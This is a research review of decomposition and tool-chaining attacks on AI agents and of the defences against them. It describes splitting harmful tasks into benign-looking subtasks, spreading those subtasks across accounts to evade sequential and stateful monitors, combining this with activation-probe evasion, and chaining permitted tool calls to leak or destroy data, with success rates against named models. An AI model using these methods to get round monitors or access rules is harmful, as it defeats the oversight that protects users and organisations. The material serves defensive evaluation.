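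GPT-4o split each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average. To check that the subtasks looked harmless, Kothamasu and colleagues showed all 1,522 of them, one at a time, to three guard models, which are classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The guards labelled 96.5% to 97.3% of the subtasks benign. Each guard therefore flagged about 41 to 53 subtasks. Even if each flagged subtask came from a different task, only 16% to 21% of the tasks would have contained one.

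In the whole version, the agent received the full task in one prompt. In the split version, it received the subtasks one by one, and the researchers cleared the conversation after each, as if the attacker were using a different account every time. Only changes to the environment, such as new files, carried over. Each task has checkpoints, such as a particular new row in a database, and a full success requires meeting all of them. The researchers used fixed rules to score about three quarters of the checkpoints and GPT-4o to help judge the rest. A split task counts as refused if the agent declines any of its subtasks.

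| Agent's model | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Full success, whole | Full success, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

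The two newest closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused more split tasks than the others, but still only about one in six or seven. Their lower success rates come mostly from failures without a refusal, which account for 35% of tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% on Opus 5. After reading the records of these runs, Kothamasu and colleagues attribute these failures to overthinking. If they are right, the attack could succeed more often as the models become more reliable. Some of the failures might also reflect caution, since the scoring counts an agent that stalls without explicitly declining as incapable.

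Besides reducing refusals, splitting a task gives the agent a plan, whereas the whole version describes only the final result that the attacker wants. In an average run, GPT-5-mini completed none of the roughly 30 whole tasks that it did not refuse. Qwen completed 21% of the whole tasks that it did not refuse. If it had completed the same share of the split tasks that it did not refuse, it would have completed about 20% of all split tasks, but it completed 32%. Most of Qwen's gain therefore seems to come from the tasks being easier rather than from fewer refusals.

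Testers could separate the two effects by giving the agent the whole harmful task together with the list of steps, which would supply the plan without hiding the purpose. The distinction matters less to an attacker, who benefits either way. The attacker still needs a capable model. A small Llama model modified to never refuse attempted all 253 whole tasks and completed none.

The gap between whole and split tasks also depends on how harmful the whole task looks. On MT-AgentRisk, an earlier benchmark, GPT-5-mini refused only 46.0% of whole tasks, and splitting them raised its success rate from 32.6% to 48.5%.

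### When the agent does the splitting

The attacker may not have to divide the task. In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which an orchestrator, a model that plans work for other agents, splits one request into subtasks. An employee might ask for live customer figures that the board can see on personal devices. The orchestrator plans to retrieve the records, reformat them and publish them to an outside service. Each step is ordinary office work, but the plan sends personal data outside the company without the required approval.

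The study covers 14 scenarios in finance, information security and human resources, with the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b as the orchestrator. Two safety classifiers passed every request and all 42 subtasks, and 10 of the 14 plans (71%) violated company policy. With so few scenarios, the true rate could be from about 42% to 92%. The researchers simulated the agents with prompted models and did not run the attacks on a working system, so the violations are only in the plans.

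As a defence, Ahad and colleagues added a judge that checks whether the whole plan violates any policy clause before any agent starts work. They report that it caught all 10 successful attacks. But an attack counted as successful only if this same judge called the plan unsafe, so it could not have missed one. The other condition for success, a scoring rubric, was met in all 14 scenarios, so the 71% attack success rate is the share of plans that the judge flagged.

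A second check is more informative because it was not used to define success. It follows data through the plan using fixed rules and flags, for example, a plan in which one step retrieves records in bulk and a later step sends them outside. It flagged 9 of the 10 attacks and none of the eight harmless plans, although a sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 31%. It also flagged three of the four plans on which the judge was undecided, so either the rules are too strict or the judge missed some violations.

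The abstract of the published version of *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* claims that every subtask passed six families of classifiers, but in the paper's results one of the six, WildGuard, flagged 16 of the 42 attack subtasks. It also flagged 7 of 24 harmless ones, so its flags would have been of little use.

The harm may also have been visible in the individual steps. When a small language model applied the policy rubric to one subtask at a time, it gave at least one subtask a score of 4 out of 5 in 12 of the 14 scenarios, which was enough for a whole plan to count as harmful. The rubric also gave false alarms on 5 of 14 requests that the researchers had rewritten to comply with policy, so it would be a poor defence by itself. But a step-by-step monitor that knew the company's rules might catch more than the general-purpose classifiers did. Ahad and colleagues' proof that no such monitor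 could work assumes that every subtask is safe when judged alone.

They also conclude that better planners make the attack more successful, because a smaller orchestrator produced violating plans in only 5 of 14 scenarios. However, the smaller orchestrator produced no plan in five of those scenarios. Five of the nine plans it did produce were violating, and the difference between that rate and the larger orchestrator's 10 of 14 could easily be chance.

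### Monitors that read across steps

A monitor that keeps track of earlier requests can judge them as a whole. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, an ICLR 2026 paper, calls this kind of defence "surprisingly easy" and tests a lightweight version, in which a small language model judges the requests cumulatively as each new one arrives. The dataset contains 4,634 tasks with split versions, covering agent work, question answering and image generation. The split attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The best monitor had a defence success rate of 93% and reportedly remained robust when attackers also inserted many random tasks.

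Pramod and colleagues used the agent tasks from that dataset to compare monitors at a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. For each series of requests, a model wrote both the agent's actions and the tools' responses. A monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the split attacks, and one that read the full history caught 96%. A rate of 78% is high for a monitor without memory, probably because this monitor judges the agent's actions rather than the user's requests. An agent that logs in with someone else's password looks suspicious even without the earlier steps.

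The full-history monitor was much worse at identifying when the harm began. Pramod and colleagues counted a monitor's first flag as on time only if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. The full-history monitor flagged 17% of attacks on time, and the best of the 14 prompted monitors flagged 50%. Most of the mistimed flags were too early. An early flag still stops the attack, but it interrupts a user whose agent has not yet done anything harmful.

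That monitor also detected prompt injections no better than chance. A version that read the same history but judged only the agent's actions was almost as good on split tasks and far better on injections, so it would be the safer choice against an attacker who might use both.

An attacker can avoid monitors of this kind by spreading the subtasks over several accounts, so that no single conversation contains them all. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built such an attack for hacking exercises. An open-weight model planned the work and gave narrow pieces of it to GPT-5.2 agents, each in a fresh conversation. The planner solved none of the exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% with the agents' help. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught nearly every attack split within a single conversation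 but only 20% of those spread over several accounts.

Brown and colleagues' defence is a stateful monitor, which keeps a memory across all accounts. A standard monitor scores each request for suspicion, and the system groups the request with similar ones from other users. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a second model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack. The system adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic. Brown and colleagues tested both monitors by hiding attacks among harmless conversations.

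| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The standard monitor does much better here than the 20% in the earlier comparison, perhaps because an attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its requests. The stateful monitor improves on this by roughly 6 to 12 percentage points. With more harmless traffic, it still missed a third of attacks and interrupted about 15 in every 1,000 harmless conversations. Real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and Brown and colleagues found that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as that number grows.

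Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the stateful monitor, with full access to its scores and groupings, and made more than 100,000 attacks. The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation, though with so few sessions the true miss rate could be as high as about 10%. It caught 528 (82%) of the 644 sessions in which they planted false evidence to mislead the second model.

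We can learn little from the 29 out of 29 result about whether remembering other accounts helps, because the standard monitor already caught nearly all attacks of that type. Brown and colleagues report that when attacks were spread over accounts, the monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up. The testers also found that they could delay a review by making related requests look dissimilar, so the researchers changed the grouping method.

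Sun and colleagues argue that no monitor of this kind can reliably solve the problem if the service cannot link the attacker's accounts. Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a harmful task. They could belong to three strangers or to one attacker who will combine the answers elsewhere. The service sees the same requests in both cases, so a monitor has to make the same decision.

Sun and colleagues collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same functionality that their 91 harmful tasks required. They allowed a defence to block at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten defences either exceeded those limits or failed to stop the attacks. On types of task that were new to the defences, the attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time with one attempt and 100% with two.

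The two studies differ mainly in their harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues drew theirs from general coding and web tasks, among which the pieces of a hacking exercise may stand out. Sun and colleagues matched the harmless requests to the attack, which removes that clue. Traffic on a real service probably falls somewhere between the two, depending on how many ordinary users make requests like the attacker's.

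Sun and colleagues find one case that favours the defender. If ordinary users make these requests from established accounts and the attacker uses new ones, a service can be stricter with new accounts. But this works only against an attacker who doesn't retry. An attacker who learned from which requests the service allowed or blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one with a fixed approach.

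### Adding probe evasion

The monitors above read text, but an operator might also use an activation probe, which reads the model's internal activations. Inputs adapted to a probe can evade it. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), one probe missed 35% of such inputs.

No published study appears to measure decomposition and probe evasion both separately and together on the same tasks. Kothamasu and colleagues compared whole and split tasks but did not test probe evasion, and Pramod and colleagues did not include monitors that read activations. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* combines splitting with other techniques, but the only ones its abstract mentions are inserted random tasks and automated red teaming.

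Splitting may already remove most of what a probe detects, which would make evasion redundant. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) similarly argues that an attacker doesn't need to jailbreak the subtasks, because each one is already benign. If a probe flagged DecompBench subtasks as rarely as the three guards did, it would miss at least 79% of the split tasks, so evasion could add little. The argument by Sun and colleagues also applies to probes, because the model computes its activations from the requests, so they can't show who will combine the answers.

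This reasoning is strongest when each subtask arrives in a fresh conversation. If the agent keeps its history, its activations on later subtasks also depend on the earlier ones. A probe might then detect a harmful purpose that the latest request doesn't reveal, and evading the probe would again be useful.

Splitting also gives the probe more chances to catch the attacker. Suppose an evasion method gets a single prompt past the probe 90% of the time. If the attacker splits the task into six prompts and the outcomes are independent, the chance of avoiding detection at every step falls to 53% (0.9^6). To keep the overall chance at 90%, the attacker would need to get past the probe about 98% of the time at each step.

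The steps may not be independent. If the method either works on all six subtasks of a task or fails on all six, the chance of passing all six stays at 90%. If no two failures fall on the same task, it drops to 40%. The chance also depends on what happens after a flag. If the operator only blocks the flagged step and the attacker can retry it once, the chance of passing each step rises to 99%, and of passing all six to 94%, assuming independent tries. If the first flag closes the account and starts an investigation, retries don't help.

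The evasion method could also undo some of the benefit of splitting. A routine request may no longer look routine after the attacker alters it to get past a probe. Something similar probably happened in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the code encoding seemed to make paraphrased requests easier for LlamaGuard-3 to catch. The alterations might also confuse the agent. If each altered subtask still works 95% of the time, all six work only 74% of the time.

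The same evasion method could produce any of these results. Suppose, for example, that the agent refuses every whole task but completes half of the split ones, with or without evasion. An attack succeeds if the agent completes the task and the probe flags nothing, and we assume these two outcomes are independent.

| How the probe responds | Not flagged, split only | Not flagged, split with evasion | Success, split only | Success, split with evasion |
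|---|---|---|---|---|
| It barely responds to the subtasks, with or without evasion | 96% | 96% | 48% | 48% |
| It recognises most split tasks, and evasion works 90% of the time per step | 20% | 53% | 10% | 27% |
| It barely responds until evasion makes the subtasks look unusual | 96% | 53% | 48% | 27% |

Evasion alone achieves nothing because the agent still refuses the whole task, so the separate effects add up to the success rate for splitting alone. The combination is additive in the first row, superadditive in the second and subadditive in the third. The combined attack succeeds equally often in the last two rows, so a tester who ran only the combination could not tell whether adding evasion had nearly tripled the success rate or almost halved it.

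### The test that would decide

The experiment needs four conditions on the same harmful tasks: the whole task and the split task, each with and without probe evasion. The whole task should include the list of steps, because otherwise the agent gets a plan only when the task is split, as in DecompBench.

Testers should score task completion and detection separately. The simplest way is to let the probe record its flags without blocking anything. If the probe stopped a run at the second step, testers would not learn whether the agent could have finished or whether the probe would have flagged the later steps. With complete records, they can calculate how often the attack would have succeeded if the operator had acted on the first flag, or only after several. They would still need runs with blocking to study an attacker who learns from being blocked.

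Splitting a task gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm as well as to detect harm. A probe that wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps will flag about 6% of harmless six-step tasks. Testers should therefore include harmless tasks in both whole and split form, and set a separate threshold for each form so that the probe flags the same share of harmless tasks in both.

The attacker should also have the same total number of queries whether it is adapting a whole task or all of its subtasks. If each of six subtasks got as many queries as the whole task, the split attack would have six times as many in total.

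Researchers should run the split conditions both in one continuous conversation and in a new conversation for each subtask, because a probe can respond to accumulated context only in the continuous one. About 250 tasks, the size of DecompBench, would be enough to distinguish 10% from 27% in the example. Differences of less than about 9 percentage points could still be due to chance, although comparing results task by task would detect somewhat smaller differences.

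## Permitted tool calls that do harm in sequence

An agent's access rules only determine whether each individual tool call is allowed. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of how this can fail. An agent permitted to read files and send web requests can leak an internal document by reading it and then sending the text to an outside server, even though both calls are allowed.

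The problem seems to be common. Schneider and colleagues cite a study by Wu and colleagues of 20 open-source agent applications with a total of 998 tools. Of the 365 vulnerabilities the study confirmed, 302 (83%) needed more than one tool.

### Why adding up the risk of each call fails

Suppose a monitor gives every file read and every web request a risk score of 1, and stops the session when the total passes a threshold.

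| What the agent does | Total score | Does the document leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a private document, then sends its text to an outside server | 2 | Yes |
| Reads a private document, then fetches a public weather page | 2 | No |
| Sends a web request, then reads a private document | 2 | No |
| Fetches ten public web pages | 10 | No |

No threshold separates the first row from the others. Raising the score for private documents doesn't help, because the first three rows all include one. Scoring a request by its content would help if the text were recognisably private, but a password can look like any other string. To recognise it, the monitor would need a record that the string came from a protected file. The leak happens when the output of one call becomes the input of the other, and a sum of separate scores doesn't capture that link.

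A sequence of permitted calls can also destroy data without leaking it. In an example from *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), an agent compresses a document, deletes the original as a duplicate, and later clears out old archives, which removes the last copy. Clearing the archives is harmful only because the agent had already deleted the original.

### How STAC builds and tests sequences

STAC, which Li and colleagues posted in September 2025 and have since revised, is an automated method for generating such sequences and testing agents on them. The attacker is the user, who knows the environment's tools and data but can't alter the tools or the agent's system instructions.

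GPT-4.1 first plans a chain of two to six tool calls that ends in harm, in which every call except the last must look harmless. It then runs each call in the environment to verify it, and repairs the chain if a call fails. Next, Qwen3-32B writes user messages that would plausibly lead to each call except the last. The result is a made-up conversation in which the agent has already carried out the preparatory steps.

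The tested agent receives this conversation as its own history, so it never decides whether to take the early steps. A GPT-4.1 planner then gets up to three turns to persuade it to make the last call, and GPT-4.1 also judges whether the attack fully achieved its goal. Li and colleagues argue that a real attacker could fabricate a history too, for example through a compromised account, but they acknowledge that a fully live test remains to be done.

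The benchmark has 483 cases, with 390 from four complex environments (banking, travel, office work and spam filtering) and 93 from 62 simpler ones. Most of the chains have two calls (229) or three (180).

Li and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, with GPT-4.1 among the most capable. The attacks succeeded 80.0% of the time on average after one turn and 91.2% after three. Seven models ended above 90%, and Magistral-Small ended at 77.8%. Magistral-Small seldom refused, so its rate was apparently lower because it sometimes couldn't complete the attack. On the final turn, the agents explicitly refused in only 1.2% of cases on average.

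All of these figures rely on GPT-4.1 to judge attacks that it also planned. No human checked the verdicts, and Li and colleagues ran each condition once. They also kept only chains that worked when the verifier ran them, so the success rates describe attacks already known to be feasible.

### What the earlier steps add

Comparing a harmful sequence with the sum of its steps is uninformative, as explained earlier, so Li and colleagues compared the full attack with a single message, written by the planner, that requested the final goal without the made-up history. On the 390 cases from the complex environments, the single message succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack.

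They conclude that spreading the intent over harmless-looking steps is critical for getting past safety mechanisms. But explicit refusals were equally rare in both conditions, at 0.5%, so most of the single messages that failed must have failed for another reason, perhaps because they lacked files or details that the history supplied. Nearly three quarters of the attacks still worked without the history.

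The full attack also had three turns to succeed, while the single message had one. Across all 483 cases on GPT-4.1, the second and third turns raised success from 87.4% to 93.4%. If the extra turns helped by a similar amount here, they account for about a quarter of the 22-point gap.

Another experiment used real file and browser tools, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and an attacker who saw only descriptions of the tools. Prepared chains succeeded 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a planner that improvised from the goal. Li and colleagues attribute the drop from 95.1% mainly to the attacker not knowing what the environment contained.

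The paper reports success rates of 35.5% for the prepared attack and 12.5% for the improvised one on the same 32 tasks, but no whole number of tasks out of 32 gives 35.5%. That figure fits 49 of 138 attempts, so the prepared attack probably had several chains per task. The improvised attack succeeded on 4 of the 32 tasks, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 29%. On the benchmark's full set of 356 tasks, it succeeded 21.1% of the time. Preparing a chain probably helps against real tools, but how much is uncertain.

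### Defences against STAC

Li and colleagues tested five defences on GPT-4.1, all of which add instructions to the agent's system prompt. Two come from earlier work: spotlighting, here applied to the user's messages, and a list of common failures. Li and colleagues wrote two more. One tells the agent to summarise the user's intent across the conversation, and the other tells it to weigh harms and benefits before each tool call. The fifth, ToolShield, adds safety guidelines derived from 124 earlier attacks in the four complex environments.

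| Defence | Attack success, one turn | Three turns | Three turns, attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% | – |
| Spotlighting | 85.3% | 92.5% | 83.9% |
| List of common failures | 85.1% | 93.2% | 83.2% |
| Summary of intent | 79.3% | 87.0% | 79.7% |
| Weighing harms and benefits | 58.6% | 86.7% | 79.5% |
| ToolShield | 68.5% | 78.1% | not tested |

With one turn, weighing harms and benefits appears to be the best defence by ten points. After three turns, it lowers attack success by less than seven points and ToolShield lowers it by more, so a tester who stopped after one turn would have recommended the weaker defence.

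The attacker did 7 to 10 points worse when it knew about the defence. Li and colleagues found that the planner tried to argue past the defence, for example by calling the request hypothetical, instead of continuing the conversation naturally. These arguments gave the agent new reasons to refuse. They take this as evidence that STAC's strength comes from the context rather than the wording of the final prompt. It may also show that GPT-4.1 is a poor adaptive attacker. A better one would ignore the knowledge if using it made the attack weaker, so the middle column is a safer guide to the risk than the last.

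Even the two defences that cover the whole conversation rely on the agent to check its own behaviour. Li and colleagues did not test a separate monitor that reads the agent's log or compares the environment before and after the agent acts. They mention that a memory-based defence called MAGE made replays of their attack chains succeed far less often, but a replayed chain can't adapt when the defence blocks it.

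### AgentLAB's longer chains

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) is a benchmark that builds on STAC's method and tests some newer models. Tool chaining is one of five attack types in its 644 test cases. The attacker has up to 20 turns, and when an attack stalls, a program called TextGrad uses written feedback from a language model to improve the next message. The table shows how often tool chaining succeeded with no defence, with a safety reminder in the system prompt, and with a LlamaGuard classifier checking the prompts.

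| Agent's model | No defence | Safety reminder | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 96.3% | 81.5% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.9% | 61.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.6% | 75.7% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94.1% | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3.1 | 90.4% | 76.0% | 66.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.3% | 57.9% | 46.7% |

Jiang and colleagues checked that GPT-5.1 consistently refused the benchmark's malicious tasks when given each task whole, so the 94.6% attack success rate under tool chaining is a large change. In STAC, by contrast, single messages already succeeded most of the time.

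The effect of the adaptive refinement on these results is unknown. Jiang and colleagues write that it significantly improves on STAC, but they give no tool-chaining results without it. They varied the number of refinement steps only for two other attack types, where more steps brought moderate gains and extra turns brought larger ones. Comparing their results with STAC's wouldn't isolate the effect of refinement, because the two studies also differ in tasks, judges and number of turns.

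Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more vulnerable to tool chaining (73.3%) than to "intent hijacking" (27.2%), in which the attacker gradually persuades the agent to do the whole task. Jiang and colleagues suggest that its safeguards resist persuasion but miss a goal that has been broken into harmless calls. The turn limit may also explain some of the gap, since intent hijacking had only seven turns and successful tool-chaining attacks on Qwen-3 took 8.5 on average.

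The LlamaGuard results cast doubt on the idea that every step looks harmless. The classifier cut the success rate of tool chaining by 24 to 48 percentage points, but never cut that of intent hijacking by more than 5. Either many of the tool-chaining prompts looked harmful by themselves, or the classifier raised false alarms and had more chances to do so in longer attacks. Running it on harmless conversations of the same length would distinguish these explanations. Until that is done, we can't assume that every successful attack in AgentLAB consisted of individually harmless steps.

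### Combining the permissions of several tools

Schneider and colleagues propose access rules that also cover how tool calls relate to each other. Their Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC), from July 2026, combines the policies of all the tools in a session into one. Each tool's policy states how sensitive its data may be (public, internal, confidential or restricted), whether it sends data outside the organisation, and in which parts of the network it may run.

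When a session starts, DSCC combines the policies by taking the strictest value of each property. A tool that reads confidential files makes the whole session confidential, and a confidential session can't include a tool that sends data outside. DSCC therefore rejects the standard example before the agent reads anything.

Checking the tools two at a time isn't always enough. Suppose one tool is allowed to run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Every pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three, so DSCC rejects the set.

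Schneider and colleagues state a formal property called monotonicity, which means that adding a tool can never loosen the combined policy. This follows from how DSCC combines the tools' policies, since another tool can raise a maximum or shrink a set of shared zones but can't lower the maximum or enlarge the set. Monotonicity doesn't guarantee that each tool's own policy was right.

The numerical results count which combinations DSCC blocks in a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies.

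| Combinations of policies | Blocked in default mode | Blocked in looser mode |
|---|---|---|
| 120 pairs | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| 560 triples | 95.5% | 60.5% |

These rates are more useful for judging how much legitimate work the policy would block. They don't measure protection, because no attacker was involved and most of the blocked combinations would be harmless in use. In the default mode, tools must have the same sensitivity level, and the catalogue rates reading files as confidential and keeping a to-do list as internal. A coding agent therefore couldn't do both. The looser mode allows that pair but still rejects an agent that reads files and searches the web. Schneider and colleagues accept such restrictions because an organisation can correct a policy that blocks legitimate work but can't undo a leak. They also suggest dividing long jobs into smaller sessions.

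The initial check ignores the order of calls, so it doesn't distinguish whether the agent reads data before or after sending something. A second phase tracks the order. It records the most sensitive data the agent has touched so far and ends the session if the agent then tries to send anything outside in violation of the policy.

Schneider and colleagues illustrate the second phase with three worked scenarios. In one, an agent reads public documents, queries employee salaries and then tries to upload a file to the cloud, at which point the system ends the session. But under the published rules and catalogue, the first phase should have rejected all three scenarios at the outset, because each combines an outbound tool with one rated for confidential data. The scenarios therefore don't show what the second phase adds to the first.

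Both phases mainly guard against data crossing a boundary. The agent that compresses a document, deletes the original and then clears the archives would probably pass, since its file tools are compatible and nothing leaves the organisation.

### Rules over pairs and longer sequences

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, August 2026) describes a system that prohibits particular combinations of actions instead of deriving the prohibition from sensitivity levels. The system records what the agent has done in the session and checks each new request against that record. If the rules forbid combining "read a confidential document" with "send an external message", the agent may do either one in a session but not both.

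Pairwise rules can miss a leak that takes three steps. Suppose an agent reads a customer record, saves it to a folder and then makes the folder public. Each step is routine, and so is any combination of two, so an operator might reasonably allow every pair. A rule against doing all three in that order would stop the leak while still allowing any two of them. Muruaga's implementation supports rules over longer ordered sequences, and he reports that they catch multi-step leaks that pass the pairwise rules.

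The list is hard to write because twenty types of action make 190 unordered pairs, 6,840 ordered triples and 116,280 ordered sequences of four. Broader types make the list shorter, but each rule then blocks more legitimate work.

Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence can produce a prohibited outcome if the list of forbidden combinations is complete and the system admits requests one at a time. The proof covers enforcement, so the operator still has to find every dangerous combination.

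To measure enforcement, Muruaga inserted a known attack call after the agent's first legitimate call, whether or not the model would have made it, in 3,154 test instances from three benchmarks. This is a sensible way to test a rule meant to hold even if an attacker fully controls the model. The rate of data leaks on AgentDojo fell from 75–100%, depending on the domain, to zero in all four domains. The system also blocked all 544 data-stealing cases from InjecAgent, another benchmark.

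But finding a sequence that the list omits would take an adaptive attacker, like those that other researchers have used against policy engines such as Progent. An attacker who only inserts a known call does not search for such sequences.

Muruaga also reports that destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. These reductions come from a separate check that limits the agent to actions relevant to a task declared in advance, so they don't measure how well the rules over sequences work. With the protection in place, the agent's success at its proper tasks fell by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in the two settings tested.

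The rules cover a single session, and the threat model assumes the attacker can't work across sessions. An agent that saves a document in one session and sends it in the next could therefore get past a rule that would have stopped it within a single session. DSCC would have the same gap if an organisation followed the advice to divide jobs into smaller sessions, unless the sensitivity label stayed with the saved file.

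### One verdict for every version of the same harm

*AGATE* (Zhang et al., September 2026) describes a more ambitious aim, which it calls decomposition invariance. The defence should reach the same verdict however an attacker divides up a harmful effect. A defence with this property would treat an agent that sends a document directly the same as one that first saves a copy, or one that sends the document in two halves.

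AGATE tracks where data came from, so it doesn't need a list of dangerous sequences. It checks whether someone with authority has approved each tool call and whether the call would carry protected material across a boundary. An approval covers only the exact details that the person saw, so changing the recipient requires a new approval.

To trace material, AGATE records fingerprints of short fragments of the text the agent reads and compares them with what the agent later tries to send. It also records the files the agent writes, so it can connect an upload with a document the agent copied two steps earlier. It keeps some records between sessions, which would help with the gap in Muruaga's rules, but it has limited space and eventually discards old entries.

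AGATE detects copied text, and Zhang and colleagues found that rewriting a call's parameters could get past it. It also blocks legitimate copying. In tests, it denied at least one call in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios, though with so few scenarios, the true share of such scenarios affected could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. Looser matching would catch more rewritten text but also block more legitimate reuse.

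Zhang and colleagues ran 63 scenarios a total of 252 times and found that AGATE's logs reproduced its live record of events for every scenario on both platforms they tried. The logs are therefore useful for investigating an incident, but they could match the live record equally well if the gate had made the wrong decisions.

Zhang and colleagues present decomposition invariance as a research objective and say that their experiments do not prove it. They write that researchers would have to control what the gate can observe, what it remembers and how the data changes on the way to establish it.

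Such a study could start with a set of harmful effects, such as the leak of a particular document, and write several versions of each that differ only in the number of steps, the intermediate files or the division into sessions. It would report the share of effects for which the gate stopped every version, since an attacker needs only one that works. Versions that rewrite the data should be grouped separately, because the gate might miss them by failing to recognise the altered text rather than by failing to follow the steps. Each harmful version would also need a harmless counterpart that makes the same calls with public data, because a gate that refused everything would also stop every harmful version.

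## Combined attacks on several layers of defence

Operators often put several imperfect defences in a row. If two layers each let through 10% of attacks, we can multiply the rates to estimate that 1% get past both, but only if the layers are independent.

### When pass rates multiply

Suppose the first layer lets through a share p of attacks and the second a share q. The share that gets past both is pq plus the covariance, which measures how much more often the layers let through the same attacks than they would if they were independent. Dividing the covariance by √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)) gives the correlation, which is zero for independent layers. The table shows the results for two layers that each let through 10%.

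| How the layers' failures overlap | Covariance | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| They never let through the same attack | −1 point | 0% |
| They are independent | 0 | 1% |
| Their correlation is 0.5 | 4.5 points | 5.5% |
| They let through exactly the same attacks | 9 points | 10% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second layer still nearly halves the attacker's success rate, but an operator who multiplied the two layers' bypass rates would predict less than a fifth of the true rate.

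Layers can fail together without sharing a flaw. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) credits Eckhardt and Lee with showing that independently developed systems fail together just because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of all attacks never get past either layer, and each layer independently lets through 20% of the rest. Each layer then lets through 10% of all attacks, but 2% get past both, twice the 1% you get by multiplying the two overall rates.

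The covariance could also be negative. One might hope for this with SAGE and the classifier gate, because each resisted attacks that broke the other.

The formula assumes that both layers see the same inputs. An attacker who adapts to each layer separately will write different prompts for each, so the results from those prompts can't be put directly into the formula.

### Seven safeguards and their overlap

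In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed posted *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, which separates three questions about a stack of safeguards: whether the same harmful requests succeed when the attacker adapts to each safeguard in turn, whether the same prompts get past several safeguards, and how often an attack on the whole stack succeeds.

An attacker who can get a request past each of two safeguards separately may not be able to get it past both together. For example, fluent prose might get the request past a gibberish filter, and a quite different prompt might get it past a guard classifier, but neither prompt will necessarily get past both.

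Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmful requests and two open chat models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. Vicuna was the main target because it is easy to attack, and a safeguard that never fails reveals nothing about overlapping failures. They tested seven safeguards:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that the model finds improbable
- a token-anomaly check, which looks for unusual text without using a model
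- two activation probes, one on an early layer of the model and one on a middle layer
- a guard model, which classifies both prompts and answers
- a priming prompt, which encourages the model to refuse
- an aggregator, which runs the model on several randomly altered copies of the prompt and returns an answer from the majority

The main attack was a genetic search, which repeatedly varies and recombines its most promising prompts. For the filter, the anomaly check and the probes, it ranked prompts that the safeguard would admit above those it would block. The priming prompt and the aggregator change the answer rather than block the prompt, so for these the search optimised prompts against the model with the safeguard in place. The guard model was too slow to check every candidate, so the search sent it the best ones in batches.

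The researchers ran each search three times. They then took the 800 final prompts from one run of each of the eight searches (seven against safeguards and one against the bare model) and tried them all on every safeguard. The last column shows the results of a second attack, in which a language model reads the target's replies and rewrites its prompts.

| Safeguard on Vicuna | Genetic search adapted to it | The 800 shared prompts | Second attack adapted to it |
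|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 73.5% | 22% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 71.3% | 7% |
| Early probe | 75% | 73.5% | 21% |
| Token-anomaly check | 74% | 72.8% | 24% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 71.1% | 21% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 73.5% | 24% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 57.0% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 1.4% | 19% |

Five safeguards had no clear effect on the genetic search, the aggregator weakened it slightly, and the guard model blocked almost all of its attacks. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt from an older attack that appends an optimised string of tokens, but none of the fluent prompts.

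In the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlation between the requests that succeeded against each safeguard ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar correlation, 0.62 on average, between runs of the same attack on the bare model with different random seeds, so the pairs' correlations do not by themselves show a large overlap between the safeguards. No pair exceeded that average by more than 0.026, while the three estimates behind it differed by up to 0.094. Controlling for how often each request succeeded on the bare model removed 71% of the association between safeguards.

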